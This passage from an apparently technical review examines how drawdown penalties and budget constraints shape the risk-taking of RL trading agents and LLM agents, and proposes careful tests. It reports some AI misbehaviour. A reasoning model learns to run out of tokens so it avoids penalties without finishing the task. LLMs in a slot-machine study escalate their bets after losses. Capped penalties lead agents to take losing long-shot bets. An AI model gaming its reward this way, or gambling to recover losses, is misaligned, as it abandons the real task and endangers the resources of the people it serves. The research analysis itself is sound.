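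Yerra and Allam argue that the slope of a squared penalty grows with the drawdown, so deeper falls push the agent harder to reduce exposure. But the policy can't respond to the depth of a drawdown it doesn't observe. Even a policy that observed the drawdown might not sell, because a penalty on the drawdown's level doesn't shrink while the account sits in cash below its peak.

DP-PPO returned 195% on average across 21 training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points and an average Sharpe ratio of 0.92. Buy-and-hold returned 244%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.03. Seven agents trained on the same observations with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.06. Yerra and Allam attribute the difference between DP-PPO and SAC to the algorithm, but they also say the two have different objectives, so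 the reward may have contributed. They tested removing the agent's news inputs but not its drawdown penalty.

### PPO-HRAP and its market rule

Duong and Huynh's agent looks much more successful. From 2020 to 2022 it returned 27.6% with a maximum drawdown of 18.5%, compared with 17.6% and 34.1% for holding SPY throughout. Over five seeds its average drawdown was 18.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

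However, the drawdown penalty is small. When the VIX is at its one-year average, the weight on an increase in drawdown is 0.05. If a fully invested account falls 2% from its peak, the logarithmic return lowers the reward by 0.0202 and the penalty lowers it by another 0.001, so the loss counts about 5% more. This increase grows to about 12% when the VIX is three standard deviations above its average and disappears when the VIX is two standard deviations below it.

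A built-in market rule probably has a much larger effect. It sets a target exposure from recent price trends and the VIX. The executed position is 60% of that target plus 40% of the exposure the neural network outputs, which can range from −100% to 100%.

| Market | Rule's target | Range the network can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, calm | 100% | 20% to 100% |
| Rising, stressed | 50% | −10% to 70% |
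| Mixed trend | 30% | −22% to 58% |
| Falling, calm | 0% | −40% to 40% |
| Falling, stressed | −10% | −46% to 34% |
| Falling, crisis | −80% | −88% to −8% |

A network that always requested 100% would be at the top of each range. Its exposure would drop from 100% in a calm rising market to 34% in a stressed falling one, even though it had not learned to reduce risk. This is a realistic possibility, because a PPO agent trained in the same simulator on profit alone had the same results as buy-and-hold. Duong and Huynh report that PPO-HRAP's average exposure was 88% when the VIX was low and 43% when it was high, but the rule alone could explain the whole difference.

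The reward also penalises positions that differ from the rule's target. If the target is 50% and the network outputs 100%, the executed exposure is 70% and the penalty is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. This penalty applies every day the gap persists and is almost as large as the drawdown penalty for a 2% fall. In validation tests, Duong and Huynh raised the rule's share of the position from 30% to 70% in four steps, and the maximum drawdown fell each time, from 18.9% to 16.5%.

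The experiment did not include the network without the rule, the rule without the network, or the full system without its drawdown penalty. The results therefore support the combined system but don't show that the penalty reduced drawdown, or that the network learned to take less risk when its own account was down. Running the rule alone would be an easy first check, since it needs no training.

### The closest test of a drawdown penalty

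Duong and Huynh's baselines isolate the effect of the drawdown penalty better than their main result does. One PPO agent trained on logarithmic returns, and another trained on the same returns minus a linear level penalty. Both used the same simulator and no market rule, so the drawdown term should be the only difference. The table gives the maximum drawdowns for SPY, QQQ (which tracks the Nasdaq-100) and DIA (which tracks the Dow Jones Industrial Average).

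| Test | Profit only | With level penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SPY, main run | 34.1% | 9.5% |
| SPY, average of five seeds | 34.1% | 35.5% |
| QQQ, one run | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| DIA, one run | 37.1% | 37.1% |

The tests don't consistently show that the penalty reduces drawdown at the expense of returns. Only the main run suggests this, with the penalised agent returning 5.9%, a third of what buy-and-hold earned. Over five seeds, average drawdown was slightly higher with the penalty than without it, and returns had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On QQQ and DIA, the penalised agent matched buy-and-hold.

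The SPY figures also conflict with each other. The main run used seed 42, one of the five seeds in the average. If one of five drawdowns is 9.5% and their average is 35.5%, the standard deviation must be at least 13 points, but Duong and Huynh report 3.2. The profit-only SAC agent's drawdown was 34.1% in the main run, which alone would contribute 6.8 points to a five-run average, but the reported average is 4.7%. Either the main runs and the five-seed runs differ in a way the paper doesn't explain, or one set of figures is wrong.

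If the five-seed figures are right, the profit-only SAC agent had better average risk ratios than PPO-HRAP, with a Calmar ratio of 1.47 against 0.45 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.86 against 0.62. It returned less, 19.8% against 27.3%. Its drawdowns on QQQ and DIA were only 6.1% and 7.2%, so an agent can apparently have small drawdowns without a drawdown term in its reward. This one may have learned to hold little of the risky asset.

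The weight on the level penalty would help explain the contradictory results, but the paper's list of settings omits it. A very small weight could leave the agent fully invested on QQQ and DIA, while a moderate one could put it so close to the threshold between shares and cash that the random seed determines which it holds.

### A clipped reward in currency trading

Saidd trained agents on hourly euro–dollar prices from 2022 to 2025, using seven versions of the clipped reward. The versions range from r1, which uses profit alone, to r7, which uses all 11 components.

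| Version | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| r2 | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| r3 | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| r4 | 43.2% | 5.7% |
| r5 | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| r6 | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| r7 (all components) | 57.1% | 2.3% |

The full reward, r7, had the highest return and the smallest drawdown. But it differs from r1 in ten components, and Saidd doesn't specify which ones the intermediate versions contain, so comparing any two versions can't isolate the effect of the drawdown penalty. All seven results come from one seed and were measured on the training data.

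The learning algorithm affected maximum drawdown almost as much as the reward did. These agents used Double DQN, which learns the value of each action with a neural network and corrects a tendency to overestimate it. With the same full reward, ordinary DQN had a maximum drawdown of 8.7% and a return of about 25%. The two algorithms' drawdowns differed by 6.4 points, compared with 8.2 points between the profit-only and full rewards.

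Saidd also measured how often agents added to winning positions (pyramiding) and to losing ones (martingale scaling). The penalty weight is 0.12 for martingale scaling and 0.05 for pyramiding. The full agent nevertheless used both about equally, with an average depth of 0.169 for martingale scaling and 0.173 for pyramiding. The profit-only agent, which had no penalty on either, averaged 0.121 and 0.113, respectively.

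These averages come closer than anything else in the five papers to directly measuring risk-taking after losses. They don't suggest that the heavier penalty discouraged it, although a single run is weak evidence. They also combine additions made in all conditions, and a position can be losing when the account isn't far below its peak, so they can't show whether the agent added more in deep drawdowns.

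In a separate experiment, Saidd changed which kinds of addition the agent could make.

| Additions allowed | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.5% | 16.7% |
| To winning positions | −2.5% | 5.7% |
| To losing positions | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| Both | 13.1% | 6.8% |

Agents that could add to losing positions did surprisingly well. Averaging down often succeeds when prices move back and forth within a range. Its main danger is a rare long trend against the position, which a single three-year sample may not contain. The result in the last row may also be unreliable, because it differs greatly from that of the full agent in r7, which seems to have been allowed the same actions and returned 57.1% with a drawdown of 2.3%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

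### Squared increases and market impact

Abbade and Costa studied how realistic trading costs change what an agent learns. Only their stock-trading environment penalizes drawdown, by subtracting the squared increase in drawdown from a differential Sharpe ratio.

The squared increase in drawdown is very small, so the penalty needs a large weight to matter. For an account with an average daily return of 0.1% and a volatility of 1%, a 2% fall from the peak lowers the Sharpe part of the reward by about 2.3. The squared increase is 0.0004, so the weight would have to be nearly 600 for the penalty to add even a tenth to that reduction. Abbade and Costa don't report the weight that their automatic search selected, so the penalty may have been substantial or negligible.

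The listed state includes recent returns, technical indicators and the share of the account in each stock. It omits the peak, the drawdown and the moving averages used to calculate the differential Sharpe ratio. The same listed state can therefore produce different rewards, depending on values the policy can't observe.

With a fixed trading cost of 0.1%, the tuned PPO agent returned 34% on the final test data, with a maximum drawdown of 20%. With a cost that grows with the size of the order, it returned 25% with a drawdown of 16%, traded less, and had a volatility of 15% instead of 19%. Both versions used the same form of drawdown penalty, so the lower drawdown and volatility came from the change in costs and possibly from the settings tuning chose for each version. The benchmark, an equally weighted Nasdaq-100 fund, returned 19%.

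The other two environments in the study have no drawdown penalty, but they can't serve as controls because they differ in other ways. One allows borrowing and short selling, and in the other the agent outputs portfolio weights instead of trades. A direct test would keep the stock-trading environment and set the penalty's weight to zero.

### The same reward, different drawdowns

Chistiakov and Yanovich kept the reward fixed and changed how the agent learned from it. The reward was the return minus penalties for new drawdown, turnover and estimated variance. Each point of new drawdown reduced the reward by a tenth of a point. In every pair of runs, both agents started with the same network weights and used the same random numbers and simulated market.

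Both agents also had a separate network that estimated future rewards, with one output for each of the four parts of the reward. One agent's training fitted only the sum of the outputs to the total reward, while the other's fitted each output to its own part. With separate fitting, the network can learn how much of a bad reward came from drawdown, which might seem helpful.

In the test conditions where market risk changed, separate fitting increased the maximum drawdown by 1.5 percentage points over 30 pairs, with an adjusted interval from 0.5 to 2.9, and reduced the net return by about 1.5 points. Chistiakov and Yanovich suggest that fitting noisy individual parts may have drawn the shared network towards unstable patterns, but they didn't test that explanation.

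This is the strongest statistical evidence from the five studies, and it shows that two agents with identical drawdown rewards can have different drawdowns. When agents differ in both reward and training method, comparing them doesn't show whether the reward caused the result.

The agent with separate fitting also did worse than a fixed policy that put 25% of the account in each asset. The gap in average return minus a penalty for variance was 0.28 basis points per step, or about 8.7 percentage points summed over the 3,072-step test. This measure leaves out drawdown, which the agent's training reward included. The fixed allocation is still a useful baseline because it requires no learning.

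### Removing one part at a time

*MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) trained an agent to decide when to close positions in S&P 500 options. The researchers then retrained it with one reward term missing at a time, using the same five seeds for each version. This method could also be used to test a drawdown penalty. Removing the term for conditional value at risk, which was meant to limit extreme losses, raised the average maximum drawdown only from 4.00% to 4.16%. Removing a term with a different purpose had a larger effect, lowering it to 3.70%.

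Raj (2025), in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, removed reward clipping from a portfolio agent. The reward had no drawdown term, but clipping it at −3% could still obscure how far a loss exceeded that limit. Without clipping, the maximum drawdown fell from 72.6% to 68.9%, the direction theory predicts, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.07 to 0.83.

The change in drawdown is probably weak evidence about clipping, however. Removing the charge for trading reduced the drawdown to 71.2%, and removing a periodic reset of the account reduced it to 69.6%. Raj used five seeds but didn't report how much drawdown varied between them. The simulation is also unrealistic, since the agent ended with more than a trillion units of wealth, compared with 43 for an equally weighted portfolio.

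Removing information from an agent can affect drawdown more than changing its reward. *LiveOption* (2026) tests language models as options traders, including on options that expire the same day. When the researchers removed information about the models' own portfolios, the average maximum drawdown in same-day trading rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, with an increase for each of the three models. Trading fell by almost half, so greater activity doesn't explain the increase.

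These models didn't train on a drawdown reward, and they were missing more information than just the running peak. A trading model without its current holdings as input can make many mistakes unrelated to drawdown. A more specific test would train a reinforcement-learning agent with and without the running peak as input, keeping cash and holdings visible both times.

Orra and colleagues isolated the effect of their drawdown barrier by testing the same system without it. None of the five studies did this for its penalty.

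### Measuring exposure as a function of drawdown

Readers can see how exposure depends on drawdown when the rule is written by hand. *Sharpe-Driven Stock Selection and Liquidiy-Constrained Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes a program that limits exposure to 80% once the drawdown passes 2% and closes all positions at 6%. Between 4% and 6%, the limit is 40% in the written description but 60% in the printed code, a discrepancy readers can find because the rule is explicit.

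A neural network doesn't provide such a list, so researchers have to measure its behaviour. No published experiment appears to report how a trained trading agent's exposure varies with its drawdown. Maximum drawdown is a poor substitute because an agent that rarely loses money may have a small one even if it would gamble heavily after a large loss.

PPO-HRAP would be a convenient place to start, because its network has only 13 inputs and Duong and Huynh have released their code. A researcher could raise the current drawdown from 0% to 30% in a trained network, hold the other 12 inputs fixed, and record the exposure the network outputs. The market rule's target would stay constant because it doesn't depend on drawdown. If the executed exposure changed by 10 percentage points, the network's output must have changed by 25.

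The combinations of inputs tested on the network have to be possible. One of the fixed inputs is the account's gain or loss since the start. If the account is 10% below its starting value, its drawdown must be at least 10%, so a 5% drawdown would be impossible.

An agent that buys more of a profitable asset in a drawdown may be taking a sensible risk, so its exposure alone doesn't show that it is gambling. The test also needs a bet that loses money on average. The agent has to encounter this bet during training, with many different peaks, so that it can learn what the bet does.

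### A test with a losing bet

The test can use the earlier bet at a wealth of 70, with a 10% chance of winning 30 points and a 90% chance of losing 5. The episode ends after this decision, and the penalty is again 2 per point of drawdown. One version of the agent trains with the penalty capped at 40, and the other without a cap.

The researcher then holds the market inputs, the wealth and the time left constant, and changes only the running peak. The table shows how much taking the bet adds to the expected score.

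| Running peak | Drawdown before the bet | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| 80 | 10 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| 90 | 20 | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| 100 | 30 | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| 110 | 40 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| 120 | 50 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

An ideal agent with the capped penalty takes the bet when its peak is between about 89 and 112, while one with an uncapped penalty always refuses it. The capped agent refuses at lower peaks because the possible loss adds too much penalty, and at higher peaks because a win still leaves the account too far below its peak to remove enough of the penalty.

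An agent that accepts the bet at peaks of 90 and 100 but refuses it at 80 and 120 is probably responding to the cap, because an agent that became generally reckless as its drawdown grew would also accept at 120. The row for 110 matters less, since the half-point advantage there may be too small for an imperfectly trained network to learn.

Removing the cap also increases the total penalty in deep drawdowns, and a larger penalty could disturb training in other ways. A third version with an uncapped penalty and a lower weight would help separate the two effects. In this example, an uncapped linear penalty should make the agent refuse at every peak, whatever its weight.

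The researcher should train many pairs of agents and compare the two members of each pair, as Chistiakov and Yanovich did. Each trained agent counts as one observation. Offering the same network the bet a thousand times measures that network's behaviour precisely, but it doesn't show whether the training method reliably produces the behaviour.

### What could mislead the test

In historical data, drawdowns tend to occur when prices are falling and volatility is high, so an agent that sells in a crash may be responding to the market and not to its own losses. Testing the agent with fixed market inputs removes this ambiguity. Duong and Huynh's comparison of exposure at high and low VIX can't replace that test because it doesn't hold the market inputs fixed.

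Exposure can also change without any decision by the agent. Suppose an account holds 80 points in shares and 20 in cash, and the shares fall by 25%. Shares now make up 60 of the account's 80 points, so exposure has dropped from 80% to 75%. The researcher should record the trade or target that the network outputs, before market rules, position limits or bans on buying change it.

An agent that seldom had a drawdown above 10% in training has had little chance to learn what to do at 30%, and its response there may only reflect how the network happens to extrapolate. Starting some training episodes with a high recorded peak would help. Researchers should also report how many training steps came close to each tested state.

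An agent whose state omits the peak will produce a flat line in this test, because none of its inputs changes. It may still be unsafe, because the network may have learned to take more risk whenever wealth is low. Current wealth may indicate drawdown even without the peak, especially if every episode starts with the same amount. To test such an agent, the researcher should vary wealth instead and offer the same losing bet at each level.

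## Agents that spend or earn a budget

Some of the drawdown results also apply to agents that manage money, computation or tool calls, but how many apply depends on whether the budget can grow. Suppose an agent is allowed 100 web searches and has 70 left. Its peak is still the 100 it started with, so its drawdown is 30. The agent can calculate this from its remaining budget without tracking the peak. If the starting budget varies and the penalty is a percentage of it, the agent also needs to know the starting amount.

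With a budget that only shrinks, an increase penalty amounts to a fixed penalty per search, and the maximum drawdown equals total spending. A level penalty penalizes each search again at every later step, so a search made with ten steps left is penalized ten times as much as one made on the last step. This encourages the agent to put off searching, which is usually a mistake because early information can improve every later decision.

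If the agent can also earn, two accounts with the same balance can have different peaks. Suppose the balance is 100 points and one decision remains. The agent can pay 10 points for a contract that has a 10% chance of paying 70, so buying it loses 3 points on average. The penalty is 2 per point of final drawdown, capped at 40.

| Running peak | Score without the contract | Score if it pays | Score if it doesn't | Average with the contract | Choice |
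|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 160 | 70 | 79 | Declines |
| 160 | 60 | 160 | 50 | 61 | Accepts |

The running peak is now a separate fact that the agent has to observe. Without the cap, the agent would decline in both cases.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a gain or a loss. If the owner adds 50 points to a balance of 70 with a peak of 100, the drawdown seems to disappear although the agent has earned nothing. Adding 50 to the peak as well keeps the drawdown at 30. An agent running a shop that spends 40 points on inventory has less cash but isn't necessarily poorer. A penalty on cash drawdown would discourage it from buying anything to sell, so the measure of wealth should include the inventory's value.

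### The remaining allowance as state

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps costs separate from the reward and limits them. Many methods limit only the average cost across episodes, often by applying a penalty per unit of cost and adjusting its size during training. With an average limit of 100, an agent can spend 50 in half of its episodes and 150 in the other half.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead aims to keep every episode within its budget. The method adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and subtracts each step's cost from it. It divides the remaining budget by the starting budget, so the agent observes 1 at the start and 0 when nothing is left. Like the augmented states for drawdown, this needs only a layer of code around the environment.

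In one test, agents balanced a double pendulum with a safety budget of 40. Two methods with average limits stayed within the budget on average but exceeded it in some episodes. The agent that observed its remaining budget had the best overall results, though it still exceeded the limit in a few episodes of a harder robot-navigation test.

Sootla and colleagues also removed the remaining budget from the state while keeping the penalty for overspending. In the double-pendulum test, the agent became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and did much worse at the task. The change did little harm in a simpler pendulum test, where episodes started from nearly the same position and so had nearly the same budget left at any given time. A designer who tested the agent only on the simpler task could wrongly conclude that it didn't need to observe its budget.

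Agents trained only on a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those amounts, though they overspent in some episodes. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably. This result supports the earlier suggestion to start some trading episodes with an existing drawdown.

### What further overspending costs

In theory, Sootla and colleagues' penalty is infinite once the agent overspends. Training needs finite numbers, so they replace the task's normal cost with a constant n at every step after the budget falls below zero. As n grows, the best achievable score approaches the one under the infinite penalty.

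Neither version penalizes overspending by 100 more than overspending by 1, since the infinite penalty can't increase and the constant doesn't depend on the amount. An agent that has overspent also gains nothing from doing the task well, because n replaces the task's cost. Overspending earlier does increase the total penalty, because n then applies at more steps.

An agent with such a budget can't return to its peak by gambling, because costs are never negative, but it may still gamble on the size of a cost. Suppose it has 10 units left and must finish a task. One method always costs 12, and another has a 20% chance of costing 8 and otherwise costs 100. With the constant penalty, the agent prefers the second method, despite its average cost of 81.6, because only that method could keep it within budget.

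Raising n doesn't remove this preference, and very large values caused other problems. In the double-pendulum test, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, though the differences were fairly small. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1.

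Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a penalty that keeps growing. Their agent runs continuously and has to meet a limit on its long-run average cost. The added state x is total overspending so far, and it can fall again when the agent spends less than its allowance. The penalty is the change at each step in a function called a Huber potential:

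- zero, if x is zero or negative
- Λ × x² ÷ (2W), if x is between 0 and W
- Λ × (x − W ÷ 2), if x is above W

Λ is the highest price per unit, and W is the amount of overspending at which the price reaches Λ. The table uses Λ = 2 and W = 10.

| Already overspent | Cost of the next unit, constant penalty | Cost of the next unit, Huber potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n at every later step | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.1 |
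| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 |

The slope of the Huber potential is at most Λ, and one step can change x by at most 1, so the penalty for a step never exceeds Λ. The total penalty can still grow without limit as losses accumulate. A designer can therefore keep rewards in a fixed range without clipping, which would add no further penalty for losses beyond the clipping threshold.

The penalties at each step add up to the potential of the final overspending, so recovering reverses earlier penalties. Because the potential is convex, the agent still has no incentive to take long shots that lose on average. Suppose an agent has overspent by 20 and can take a bet with a 10% chance of recovering all of it and a 90% chance of losing 5 more. The potential is 30 now and would average 36 after the bet, so the agent declines. If the balance can recover, a constant penalty would be the same however much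 the agent had overspent, so the agent would accept the bet. Sootla and colleagues didn't design their method for that case.

Λ has to be high enough that the agent gains nothing by overspending. Yu and colleagues set it to 2 ÷ γ, where γ is an average surplus per step that some policy can achieve. If γ is 0.1, Λ is 20, while an extra unit of allowance is worth at most 10 to the best policy. They set W to the square root of the number of steps, about 179 for 32,000 steps. The penalty for the first unit of overspending is then only 0.06, so this method doesn't suit a budget that the agent must never exceed.

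With high probability, the method's total overspending grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so average overspending per step shrinks towards zero. This has been proved for problems with a limited number of states and actions. In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps, the method overspent less and lost less reward than the closest earlier method.

As Yu and colleagues use it, the Huber potential doesn't measure drawdown. An agent that saves 50 units and then overspends by 50 is back at zero and has no penalty, although it is 50 below its peak. A designer could instead put the current drawdown into the same formula. An agent with a wealth of 70 and a peak of 100 that is offered the earlier long shot would then score 20 for declining and 14.5 for accepting. Yu and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this version.

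### Answering before the tokens run out

A language model that reasons before it answers often has a limit on how many tokens, or word fragments, it can generate. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens. If the reasoning uses up its share, the program stops the reasoning and leaves the remaining tokens for the answer. The model can still run out of tokens before it finishes the answer.

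Chen and Li gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, answering is worthwhile at any chance of being right. With a penalty of 0.25, the model needs at least a 20% chance of being right to break even, and with a penalty of 1 it needs 50%. Rewarding the model for not answering raises the threshold further. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.2 for no answer, the threshold would be 60%.

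The table shows the larger model's results on 500 test problems. The remaining attempts produced no valid answer for other reasons.

| Reward for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| −0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% |
| −1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% |

Before this training, the model gave right answers 28.6% of the time and wrong answers 10.6% of the time under the same token limit, so training with the full penalty barely changed either figure. With the full penalty, the model used more tokens on average than without it (3,628 versus 3,423) and finished fewer answers.

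The training method helps to explain this. It compares several attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that five of eight attempts are wrong and three run out of tokens. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average reward is −0.625. Running out of tokens earns zero, which is above average, so training encourages it. Without a penalty, all eight rewards are zero, and training on these attempts doesn't change the model. A weak model may therefore learn to stop answering before it learns to solve the problems.

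Chen and Li also tried an explicit option to decline, with the full penalty for wrong answers. The larger model used it on only 0.6% of these problems and ran out of tokens on 44.8%. Declining and running out both earned zero, so the model gained nothing by stopping early. A small reward for unused tokens might have changed that, although it could also have discouraged useful reasoning.

Chen and Li's preferred method trains without a penalty and decides afterwards which answers to submit, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its least likely tokens. This gave 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong answers, which is more right and fewer wrong than training with the full penalty. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they trained two models without a penalty but only one with each penalty.

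The study shows that a penalty for bad outcomes can train an agent to use up its budget without finishing the task. It doesn't test drawdown, because the token budget only shrinks during a problem and resets for the next one, and no reward depends on an earlier peak.

### Language models with money to manage

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also gave language models trading accounts, gambling money and simulated businesses. None of the studies below measured how a model's risk-taking changes as its account gets further from an earlier peak.

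*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine where players lost an average of 10% of each bet. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. When the models could bet between $5 and $100, their bet as a share of their balance rose by an average of 58% after a loss. When the bet was fixed at $10, that share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk.

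The 58% probably overstates the response to losses. The measure counts decreases as zero, so even random changes in the bet would produce an average increase. The share also rose by 28% after a win. Another experiment gives stronger evidence that control over the bet matters. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a bet of up to $70 once and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round, partly because it then played for longer.

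Risk-taking after a loss differs from risk-taking in a drawdown. A balance that goes from $100 to $40 and then $60 has just had a win but is still $40 below its peak. If it instead goes from $100 to $160 and then $150, it is only $10 below its peak after a loss. Lee and colleagues didn't compare bets made at the same balance with different peaks, though they could if they kept the round-by-round records.

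*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined two groups of trading agents over about six months. In the second group, which traded mostly simulated money, the user's risk setting largely determined how much the agents borrowed, and recent profits and losses had no comparable effect. Barton and colleagues didn't analyse borrowing by drawdown, so they could have missed a change in borrowing when an account was far below its peak.

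The results also suggest that telling a language model about its risk may not be enough to make it take smaller positions. Agents often stated how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position, but they chose the same position sizes. The exchange closed 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% of the others.

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report that four agents kept their declared risk stable after losses. The study covers 2,627 trades, 82% of them simulated, and comes from the company that built the agents. It compares individual trades rather than account values, and the 29% drawdown it mentions is a fall in the market.

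Two other studies use reference points that differ from the account's peak. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that simulated traders with strong loss aversion tended to keep their trading style after losses, especially below break-even. An account can be well above break-even and still far below its peak. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models keep buying when a share is below its own highest price.

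Agents that run simulated businesses can have very large drawdowns. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, gave 16 models $1 million each to run a software company for 500 days. In its best run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million but finished with about $33,000, a fall of 99.5%. The result doesn't show that the model gambled to recover its losses. In an earlier business simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), failures typically began with simple misunderstandings, such as a model believing an order had already arrived.

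Notes from the *CEO-Bench* runs show Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly planning to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Chen and colleagues didn't compare such plans with how far the company was below its peak. Even without a drawdown penalty, the scoring could encourage risk. The score is final cash, and the simulation ends when cash falls below zero, so a nearly bankrupt company has little left to lose.

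*CEO-Bench* clears the model's history at the start of each simulated week, except for a memory file that the model writes. The model then has its earlier peak cash balance only if it saved the figure in that file or looks it up in the company's cash records.
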